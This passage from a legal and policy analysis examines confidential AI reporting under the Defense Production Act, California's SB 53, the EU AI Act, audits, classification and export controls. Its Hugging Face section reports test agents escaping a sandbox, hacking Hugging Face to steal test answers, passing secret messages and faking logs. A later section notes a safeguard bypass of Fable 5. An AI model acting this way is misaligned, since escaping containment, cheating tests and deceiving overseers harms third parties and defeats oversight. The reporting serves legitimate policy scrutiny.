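Under the proposal, companies had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. This duty didn't depend on a company's own judgment of whether the model was dangerous, which made it hard to avoid. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, for which the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations.

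A cluster was reportable if its network ran faster than 300 gigabits a second and its theoretical maximum exceeded 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed takes 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A company with half as many chips could pass 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, so it would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

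The rule applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. It did not cover a Chinese company training in China or, apparently, a subsidiary that an American company had incorporated abroad, if the subsidiary did the training there.

Notifications were due on the 15th of January, April, July and October and had to cover plans for the following six months. A company planning to start a large training run on September 1 would have had to notify BIS by April 15, four and a half months earlier. If BIS sent its questions on May 1, the company would have had 30 days to answer, then 14 days to correct an incomplete response and seven days to answer any request for clarification. BIS could therefore have had a fairly full account of the project by midsummer, before training began.

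When BIS asked for red-team results, the company in the earlier example would also have had to report its score of fourteen out of twenty on the practice networks, even if it did not plan to release the model. A company whose large projects had ended would have had to confirm every quarter that it had nothing to report, and could have stopped after seven confirmations in a row.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the reporting threshold, since all or nearly all models then in use fell below it. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies, which is a small burden for a company that can afford a training run of this size.

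BIS can subpoena a developer that refuses to report and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Under the Act, a willful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would presumably take the prison term seriously. Under BIS's general survey regulations, published in the Federal Register (2015), a private nondisclosure agreement does not excuse a refusal. But BIS may exempt an organization that has been in business for less than a year, which could include a well-funded new AI laboratory.

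### Confidentiality under section 705(d)

Section 705(d), codified at 50 U.S.C. 4555(d), protects information that the government obtains under section 705 if the president deems it confidential or the person supplying it requests confidential treatment. Nobody may publish or disclose that information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both.

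A company can get this protection by asking, without showing that the information is a trade secret or that disclosure would do any harm. In practice it doesn't need to ask, because under the 2015 regulations BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, and it proposed to do the same with the AI reports. The Commerce Department's Under Secretary for Industry and Security now holds the president's delegated power to lift the protection.

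The Under Secretary can consider only the national defense, not the public interest in general. Because national defense includes homeland security, he could probably publish a warning that a model can shut down power grids. He would struggle to justify telling voters that a company had broken a safety promise, unless the breach itself threatened national defense. The company could presumably still publish its own results, as it can under other confidentiality rules.

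A FOIA request for the answers would probably have failed. FOIA's third exemption covers records that another statute protects. Under the test in the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, that statute must either leave officials no discretion to release the material, or set particular criteria for withholding it or refer to particular types of material. Section 705(d) leaves the president some discretion, so it would have to pass the second test. It seems to, because it covers one type of material, the information the government obtains under section 705. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes a 1987 case against the Commerce Department in which a federal court accepted a comparable law on surveys of international investment. If a judge disagreed about section 705(d), BIS could still rely on the exemption for confidential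 commercial information. A requester might have done better to ask for the blank questionnaire or the number of companies that received it, since neither came from the companies.

It is less clear whether Congress could see the reports. Section 705(d) contains no exception for Congress. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph to protect data collected under wartime price controls. That paragraph expressly allowed disclosure to Congress, its committees and the Justice Department, but Congress repealed it in 1992. A newer part of the same chapter, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, lists exceptions for Congress, other American agencies and allied governments. A Commerce Department lawyer could therefore argue that Congress deliberately left such an exception out of section 705(d). A committee would answer that the ban is aimed at release to the public, and could subpoena the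 reports. Until the dispute was settled, the department would have had a defensible reason to delay.

Sharing within the executive branch looks easier. BIS carries out many of its surveys at the request of other agencies, such as the Defense Department, so it presumably doesn't regard showing them the findings as disclosure. If it did, the Under Secretary could determine that keeping a model's hacking score from the NSA would harm the national defense, a determination that would be harder to make for a state regulator.

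### Storing the reports

BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Yet under its draft, companies would send their quarterly notifications by email. A notification alone would reveal planned training runs, which a foreign intelligence service can't easily learn about elsewhere, and BIS would hold the plans of every leading American developer in one place.

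Bullock summarizes the comments from the two best-known respondents. Anthropic asked BIS to handle companies' answers securely, give them more time to answer, change some definitions, and require reports twice a year instead of quarterly. Twice-yearly reports would have meant fewer sensitive messages and, because each notification covered plans for the next six months, would still have included every planned run. But BIS would have learned later about changes of plan. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only standardized information relevant to national security, and to use it only to make sure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained available. Neither company objected to mandatory reporting itself.

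### Does the Act reach this far?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected in its comment that the Act is an emergency law, and that the government shouldn't use it outside emergencies for purposes only loosely connected to defense production. Several prominent Republicans had made much the same complaint about the executive order. President George H. W. Bush had raised a similar concern in 1992, when he said that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of the people who own and work in American businesses.

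BIS had answered in its notice that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI and would have to build the most capable models into their products to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know how many companies were developing such models, how reliable the models were, and whether an enemy could sabotage or steal them. BIS also wanted to know what the models could do in an enemy's hands, so that it could judge whether the defense industry needed new investment to counter them.

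Bullock thinks the critics' policy objection was fair but their legal argument was weak. The Act's definition of national defense covers much more than weapons, and presidents of both parties have used the Act for other purposes, such as supplying California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. He quotes Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, who wrote in 2021 that section 705 "is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong". Baker also predicted that using the section on private AI companies would be controversial.

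A narrower objection is that section 705 surveys have normally been one-off studies, whereas the AI reports would have continued indefinitely. BIS called its surveys "one-time exercises" in the 2015 Federal Register notice. Bullock replies that nothing in the Act forbids continuous reporting. The text supports him, since it lets the president require people to file reports and keep records, and sets no limit on how often.

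However, section 705 also requires officials to define the "scope and purpose" of an inquiry before they begin it. The proposed rule listed topics for BIS's questions but added that the questions "may not be limited to" them, and Bullock expected both the questions and the purposes to change as AI developed. This flexibility is useful to a regulator but fits badly with the requirement to define the purpose first. The rule would have been easier to defend in court if BIS had granted OpenAI's request for standardized questions and a single stated purpose.

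Later events have weakened the argument that AI is too remote from national defense for the Act to cover it. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration used the Act to put $42 million toward a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, offer up to $50 million for power lines in Virginia and West Virginia, and promise help expanding a Texas oil refinery. The administration relied on the Act's spending powers, not section 705, and its decisions don't bind any court. But a government that treats a civilian pipeline as national defense would struggle to argue that a model able to break into military networks is unrelated to it.

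### After the order was revoked

BIS had not finalized its proposed rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the quarterly reports never became compulsory. In October 2024, Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the rule but warned that a new administration might scrap it.

Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still cites that section as its authority for other mandatory surveys. BIS sent its January 2024 survey before it had proposed an AI rule, so a future administration could probably send AI companies another under the existing regulations.

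The answers companies gave in 2024 should still be confidential, because section 705(d) protects whatever the government obtained under section 705. That protection doesn't depend on the order that prompted the survey. Section 705 also doesn't require the department to return or destroy the answers.

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. Those provisions lapsed in October and November 2025. A defense law then extended them to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) describes a stopgap funding bill that moved the date to December 11. The bill became law in early September, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported.

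Section 705 is one of the parts of the Act that expire, but its text lets the president keep gathering information for two years after the Act ends. It has no similar provision extending confidentiality. If the Act lapsed again, companies might have to rely on FOIA's exemption for commercial information and the general law against officials revealing trade secrets.

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August nobody had introduced a Senate version, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The legislative news service Legis1 reports that the bill would create a subcommittee to assess how AI and other technologies affect defense supply chains.

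### Was it a good design?

The reporting requirement would have given the government better information than any of the disclosure laws do. BIS would have learned about large training runs before they started and where the computing clusters were, and it could have asked follow-up questions. A foreign intelligence service would have learned little from public sources beyond the thresholds and the number of companies expected to report, and would have had to break into the government's files or find a leaker to learn more.

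But the public would have learned no more than a foreign intelligence service. If a company's answers had shown that it broke its own safety policy, BIS could have sent more questions, but section 705 gave it no power to stop the company from releasing the model. Outsiders wouldn't have known that BIS had been told of the breach, so they couldn't have asked why it didn't act.

BIS would have had trouble publishing even totals, because so few companies were involved. If three of them had together used 2 × 10^27 operations, each could have subtracted its own figure to work out its two rivals' combined total. General conclusions would have been safer to publish. BIS's industry studies traditionally end in a long written assessment, where it could have said, without identifying any company, whether developers as a group were protecting their weights adequately.

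The secrecy probably also made the system easier to abolish. No journalist, investor or safety researcher had read any of the reports, so none of them lost anything when the order was revoked. Bullock thought Congress should ideally authorize such a system explicitly. The FRONTIER Act would do this only in part, because it leaves out training compute and clusters.

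## Confidential reports to regulators

The Commerce Department's reporting scheme rested on an executive order, so President Trump could end it with a signature. The confidential channels in California and the European Union are harder to abolish because they are written into law. But California's law didn't require a report on the best-known AI safety incident of 2026.

### The Hugging Face break-in

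In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well agents built on two of its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents exploited an unknown software flaw, escaped the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

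SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If OpenAI discovered its incident on July 21, the report would have been due by August 5. The deadline was arguably earlier, because the company had detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The proposed FRONTIER Act would allow only 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

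The date turned out not to matter. On August 10 Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The California Legislature had limited critical safety incidents to four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and does harm
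- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased model and no one was injured, SB 53 would apparently not require the company to tell the state. This is a strange gap in a law that lets companies redact documents for national security. The FRONTIER Act bill would require companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even when no one is injured.

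Only the fourth category could have covered the Hugging Face breach. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought every part of that category was open to dispute, partly because outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack. These findings made the deception hard to deny, but catastrophic risk was still open to dispute. A developer has to judge that risk before it knows whether it must file a report, and officials need the report to judge the risk themselves.

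### What happens to a report

Suppose the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had died. If more deaths were imminent, OpenAI would have had 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority, which could be the police rather than the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The ordinary report would go to Cal OES through the portal on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, which belongs to the state's cybersecurity center. The report could fit on one page and must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model in-house. SB 53 allows the company to amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't require it to.

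The Office must review the report, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand logs, interview engineers or order the company to change anything. The Office or the attorney general may send the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. CalMatters (2025) noted that even legislators may get a version without the details that companies call trade secrets.

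Journalists can't get the report through a records request because it is exempt from California's Public Records Act. The state constitution requires legislators to justify such an exemption, and they wrote that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The exemption never expires, even though the risk to the response ends when the response does and the risk to public safety often fades.

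Members of the public can use the same portal, so Hugging Face could have filed a report itself. The Office must review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from anyone else. The victim of an attack will often know about it first, as Hugging Face did, so the Office should have to review the public's reports too.

The public gets an anonymized and aggregated account of the incidents the Office has reviewed, with the first due on January 1, 2027. California's official listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, names the Legislature as the recipient and has a column for a web link, so anyone will probably be able to read the report. It may not contain much, because there are so few frontier developers that any useful description would identify the company, and the Office must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.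 The first report could accurately list no critical safety incidents, even though OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the year it covers.

Some reports could also go to the federal government instead of California. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent to its own, and a company that follows that rule then complies with SB 53 even if it sends nothing to the state.

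The state did eventually act on the breach, but through its ordinary legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI about its security (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued in November, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). By then OpenAI had asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

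New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out, so their laws have the same gap.

### Summaries of risk from in-house use

Large developers can replace the usual three-month interval for their in-house risk summaries with "another reasonable schedule" that they choose. The FRONTIER Act bill would require the Under Secretary for AI Security to agree to the schedule.

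SB 53 requires companies to summarize "any" assessment, so a company can report less by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty without minimum standards rewards companies for skipping assessments or doing them badly. SB 53 limits this problem somewhat by holding companies to their published frameworks.

These summaries are harder to share than incident reports. SB 53's clause on onward sharing covers incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries, and the yearly report doesn't have to cover them either. Suppose the summary from the company in the earlier example includes the fourteen break-ins on twenty practice networks, and an analyst in Sacramento thinks the NSA should know. The law doesn't clearly let the analyst share the summary. The analyst could argue that an NSA official has a "specific need to know", but the law seems to use that phrase for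 the Office's own staff.

The restriction protects the most sensitive information the state holds, which is a reasonable aim. But federal agencies can do more than a state emergency office about a model that can break into networks. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that states would restrict sharing with those agencies. The legislature could fix this by allowing the Office to send the summaries to named federal agencies and to a few legislators under the same duty of secrecy. The proposed FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the equivalent federal reports.

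### The European channel

The AI Office can get much more information than California's emergency officials can, including the engineering details and full test results in a company's technical documentation. A signatory to the Code of Practice has five days to report its model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights, even if no one is hurt.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations under the Act, and public and national security interests. Authorities must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. Neither SB 53 nor section 705 of the Defense Production Act requires deletion.

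Anyone can ask the Commission to release confidential reports under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, but it has to consider whether an overriding public interest favors release. California's exemption has no such requirement.

European authorities may exchange information with each other and issue warnings. Article 78 includes a duty to consult the national authority that supplied information before disclosing it, but that duty seems to cover only high-risk systems used by police, border or asylum authorities, so it would do little to protect information about a frontier model. The Commission and member states may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Article 78 doesn't require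 the company's consent. Arnold and Llerena welcome this power because the EU could use it to tell the United States about AI security incidents.

### American models and a foreign regulator

Americans who worry about espionage may ask why a foreign regulator should hold these details. The United States has no say over how the AI Office stores them or whom it hires. Hackers have also stolen an American company's files from a European regulator before. In December 2020 they broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency found that someone had altered part of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines.

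The extra copy of a confidential report probably matters more than the regulator's location. Hackers have broken into American agencies and AI companies too, and a spy who wants a training method would do better attacking the company that invented it. EU officials have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave their jobs. The Code also lets a signatory redact its model report to the AI Office where national security laws that bind the company require the redaction. The US government could therefore keep a particular finding from the AI Office if it had a legal basis for making the finding secret.

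The AI Office could send staff to the company's premises to read the most sensitive results and take away only a conclusion. This would protect American models better than a general refusal to cooperate, which would expose the company to fines.

### Why secrecy can bring out information

Political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied a version of this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) and *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020). One of their main cases is nuclear intelligence. A government that discovers another country's secret nuclear site wants international inspectors to act, but publishing the evidence might reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities, so the government often says nothing. If inspectors can receive the evidence in confidence, protect it and check it themselves, the government can share it with less risk.

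Carnegie and Carson found that governments shared more intelligence with the International Atomic Energy Agency after it became better at protecting secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warned that this arrangement gives well-informed states subtle influence over the agency, because they choose what intelligence to share.

AI companies behave in much the same way. For the November assessment, Anthropic let METR see internal data that it refused to publish. But Carnegie and Carson's argument applies most directly to information that someone is free to withhold. SB 53 compels companies to file, so confidentiality can mainly make them more candid, for example by encouraging an engineer to attach three pages of detail to the "short and plain statement". The warning about influence also applies, because California's officials see only what the companies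 choose to put in their summaries.

Law professor Frank Pasquale offers a way to reduce that influence. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about secretive finance and internet companies, he argues for "qualified transparency", which varies how much is disclosed, to whom, and how soon. A small group of outside experts, bound to secrecy, could examine everything immediately, so they, rather than the company, would choose what to look at. The public would get less detail or get it later.

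### Auditors who can see everything

The FRONTIER Act bill comes close to this model. The US House of Representatives text gives the yearly compliance auditor full access, but lets the company require the auditor to work on its premises, keep the material confidential, and leave without copies or notes. An auditor under these restrictions would have no file for a foreign intelligence service to steal.

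A legal right of access would be a big improvement on voluntary access, which can exclude the questions an auditor would most need to ask. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI limited them to the 18-day period from June 26 to July 13. The two groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem, Mission Local reported.

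The bill's security rules could still restrict auditors too much. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of documents or defend a finding that the company disputes. Security rules for the licensed verifiers who would assess the biggest developers must be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on access. Congress should also apply both conditions to the yearly audits.

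A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model by emergency order. SB 53 doesn't connect a confidential report to a decision in this way. Verifiers' reports to the government would be exempt from FOIA, so the public would see only the redacted versions.

California is moving in the same direction. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor announced proposals for mandatory independent testing, broader incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Two recent state laws create a framework for independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors.

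### Lessons from aviation and nuclear power

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly missed the same ridge after misreading the same approach instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA soon handed the reports to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, as long as the violation didn't involve a crime or an accident. NASA removes identifying details, warns the FAA and others of hazards, and puts many of the anonymized reports in a public database. It has received more than two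 million reports.

Like aviation's reporting system, SB 53 keeps reports confidential, but it doesn't grant immunity or send the reports to a neutral body. The Office of Emergency Services can pass a company's report to the attorney general, who can sue the company, so lawyers will probably write these reports very carefully. A separate body that collected near misses from engineers at every laboratory, and had no power to punish anyone, might learn more. But anonymity would be harder than in aviation, where thousands of pilots make similar mistakes. A description of 700 agents coordinating through a hidden message board, for example, would identify OpenAI.

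Nuclear safeguards information is a better model for security secrets. This unclassified but restricted category includes a power plant's security plans and alarm layouts. Under a 1980 amendment to the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can punish anyone who discloses such information without permission, not only the plant's owner. Access requires a background check and a need to know. The amendment also requires the NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed to protect the public.

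The nuclear system works fairly well because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't depend on what plant owners write. It stations inspectors at every operating plant and stages mock attacks to test the guards. It sends Congress a yearly report on the results and publishes a version that omits the details. An AI regulator would need to find hazards nobody knew about, as the aviation system does well, and also check known defenses without revealing them to attackers, as the nuclear system does.

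### Theft, staffing and reports that go nowhere

A regulator's archive of confidential reports is an attractive target for hackers. Chemical plants used the federal Chemical Security Assessment Tool to send CISA lists of their hazardous chemicals, assessments of their own vulnerabilities, and site security plans. In January 2024, hackers broke into the tool through a flaw in remote-access equipment made by Ivanti and returned several times over two days. Only days earlier, CISA had ordered other agencies to deal with flaws in the same equipment. The data were encrypted, and CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied any, but in June it warned the companies that the hackers might have done so.

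Congress had let the chemical security program lapse in July 2023, so CISA was still storing these files six months after it lost the authority to run the program. CISA might have deleted some of them under a rule like the one in Article 78. California's portal will hold less detail than the chemical tool did, which is one advantage of asking companies for so little.

Regulators also need people who can understand the reports they receive. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) recommends that California strengthen its ability to evaluate AI models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The pool of experts is small, as the careers of the report's 18 writers and advisers show. One has since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, one to Anthropic and one to OpenAI. These moves don't mean that anyone has favored industry, but an official who hopes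 for a job at a frontier laboratory has a reason to be lenient with it, and outsiders can't check for leniency because they can't read the reports.

Private auditors have the same problem, and it is worse for them because the company they audit chooses and pays them. The proposed FRONTIER Act would bar auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and would bar payment that depends on the audit's result. Licensed verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year. However, the bill would also make them immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, which would weaken one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

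Even an expert, honest regulator may do nothing. At the August hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The nuclear system, with far more staff and legal power, has failed in this way too. In March 2007 the NRC received a letter alleging that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the concern to the plant's owner, Exelon, which reported that it couldn't substantiate the allegation. In September a television station obtained a guard's video of his colleagues asleep, and within weeks the NRC sent a special inspection team and Exelon dropped the security contractor.

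## Legal means of making privately developed AI details secret

When a regulator keeps a company's report confidential, the company can still publish the same facts. The US government has several other legal powers to prevent publication, but Congress wrote them for nuclear weapons, patents and exports, and none covers all of a private laboratory's research.

### Why officials can't simply classify it

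Executive Order 13526 still limits classification to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. The Obama administration wrote this ownership test into the order's definition of "information" and barred officials from classifying basic research that isn't clearly related to national security. In September 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* criticized the fact that executive orders still govern almost all classification, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

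A president could rewrite the executive order on classification without Congress, but an executive order only directs federal agencies. An engineer at a private laboratory who has never signed a secrecy agreement wouldn't have to keep her work secret just because an official had classified a copy of her notes. The Espionage Act protects national defense information whether or not it is classified, but courts have generally applied it to facts that the government itself was keeping secret.

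The order doesn't define "control", so the term's meaning is somewhat open to argument. RUSI notes that President Trump has favored the government taking stakes in AI companies, as it did with the chipmaker Intel. A minority shareholder doesn't normally control a company's research, so a minority stake would be a weak basis for classifying that research.

### Contracts and clearances

The simplest way for the government to make a company's work secret is to pay for it. In a classified contract, the agency specifies which information is classified, and the company's premises and staff need security clearances. If the company in the earlier example tests its model on the twenty practice networks under an NSA contract, the NSA can classify the score because the company produced it for the government. If the company had run the same test a month earlier for its own purposes, the score would normally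 still belong to the company.

A contractor's employee may also unexpectedly produce information that seems to need classification. The order requires the employee to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

Courts readily enforce these agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he hadn't submitted for review, even though the government conceded for purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

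However, a company can refuse the contract, although that may be expensive. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after talks broke down over limits on military use of its models, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). The dispute wasn't about secrecy, but other companies may have concluded that refusing the Pentagon is risky.

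### Secrecy orders on patents

An inventor can trigger a secrecy order by applying for a patent. If the head of an interested agency decides that publishing the application would harm national security, the Patent Office must withhold the application and the patent for as long as national security requires (Federal Register, 2025). The mildest of the three types of order works much like an export control, while the strictest forbids the inventor from disclosing the invention to almost anyone without permission.

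These orders have become more common. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,471 in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. Agencies imposed 356 new ones in 2024, compared with 45 in 2020. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356, and the NSA sponsored only two. Nobody outside the government knows how many involve AI.

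Some of the orders apply to inventors who have no government contract. These made up 43 of the 85 new orders in 2018, and the Federation of American Scientists called them "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain a private person's speech in advance.

An AI company can avoid this system by not applying for a patent. A patent would publish its training method, so a company that wants to keep the method from rivals will usually prefer a trade secret. People don't usually patent test scores or model weights. The system therefore mostly affects inventors who were willing to make their work public.

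### Information that is secret from birth

The Atomic Energy Act goes much further than the classification order. Its category of "Restricted Data" covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. People call such information "born secret" because no official has to decide that a particular fact is dangerous. The Energy Department maintains that the rule covers private work too, and in 2001 it classified parts of an Australian company's laser method for enriching uranium.

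The Atomic Energy Act could affect an AI company that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear weapon. If the model answers correctly, the transcript may be Restricted Data even if no government official has ever seen it. But the Act doesn't cover training methods or a model's scores on hacking tests.

It is also doubtful how far a court would enforce the rule against someone who had only combined public facts. The best test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist with no access to classified documents who had pieced the explanation together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

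American courts almost never forbid publication in advance. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren nevertheless granted a preliminary injunction. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it wasn't a do-it-yourself guide. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also pointed out that the Act expressly allowed injunctions, while no law had expressly allowed them in the Pentagon Papers case.

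The injunction lasted about six months. While the parties argued, a researcher found reports with sensitive details about the bomb on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much the same ideas. The government dropped the case, *The Progressive* published the article, and no appeals court decided whether the injunction was constitutional.

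The government would have a harder time blocking an article about AI. Congress hasn't passed a law for AI like the Atomic Energy Act, which Warren relied on. A journalist who pieced together a company's training method from papers and job advertisements might also help a rival save money, but that is a far smaller harm than thermonuclear annihilation. It is less clear whether the First Amendment would protect publishing a model's weights. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that it protects computer source code, but weights may be treated differently because people can't read a trillion numbers the way they read code.

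### Export controls

Export controls restrict who may receive information. The Commerce Department can put a technology on its control list or use an "is informed" letter to notify a single company of a license requirement. The company then needs a license to send the technology abroad or to release it to a foreign national in the United States, which the rules treat as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign nationals under these rules. The State Department runs separate controls on technical data about weapons, which could cover a model built specially for a weapon.

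Export controls can keep a company from sharing information selectively with foreigners, but they are poorly suited to stopping it from publishing that information. A company might need a license to show a controlled training method to one Canadian engineer, yet the rules generally don't cover information that the company has published. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects the exception for published software to the First Amendment.

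The Biden administration planned to add the weights of advanced models to the export control list. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May 2025, but a year later it used an "is informed" letter to impose broader controls.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on June 9, 2026. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive raised this with White House officials on June 12, according to Sy and Hudgins of PBS NewsHour.

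That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He said military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

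| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | Small group of trusted partners |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | No customers | Approved US organizations, including their foreign staff |
| July 1 | Public | Approved US organizations, with talks on readmitting others |

Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, but it offered no exemptions for Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Under the letter, a Canadian engineer at Anthropic could for a few days use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but still needed a license for Fable 5, the safer one.

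Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new filter blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, and that every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the single working exploit in Amazon's report. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said instead that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. The public evidence fits Anthropic's account better, though Amazon's report isn't public.

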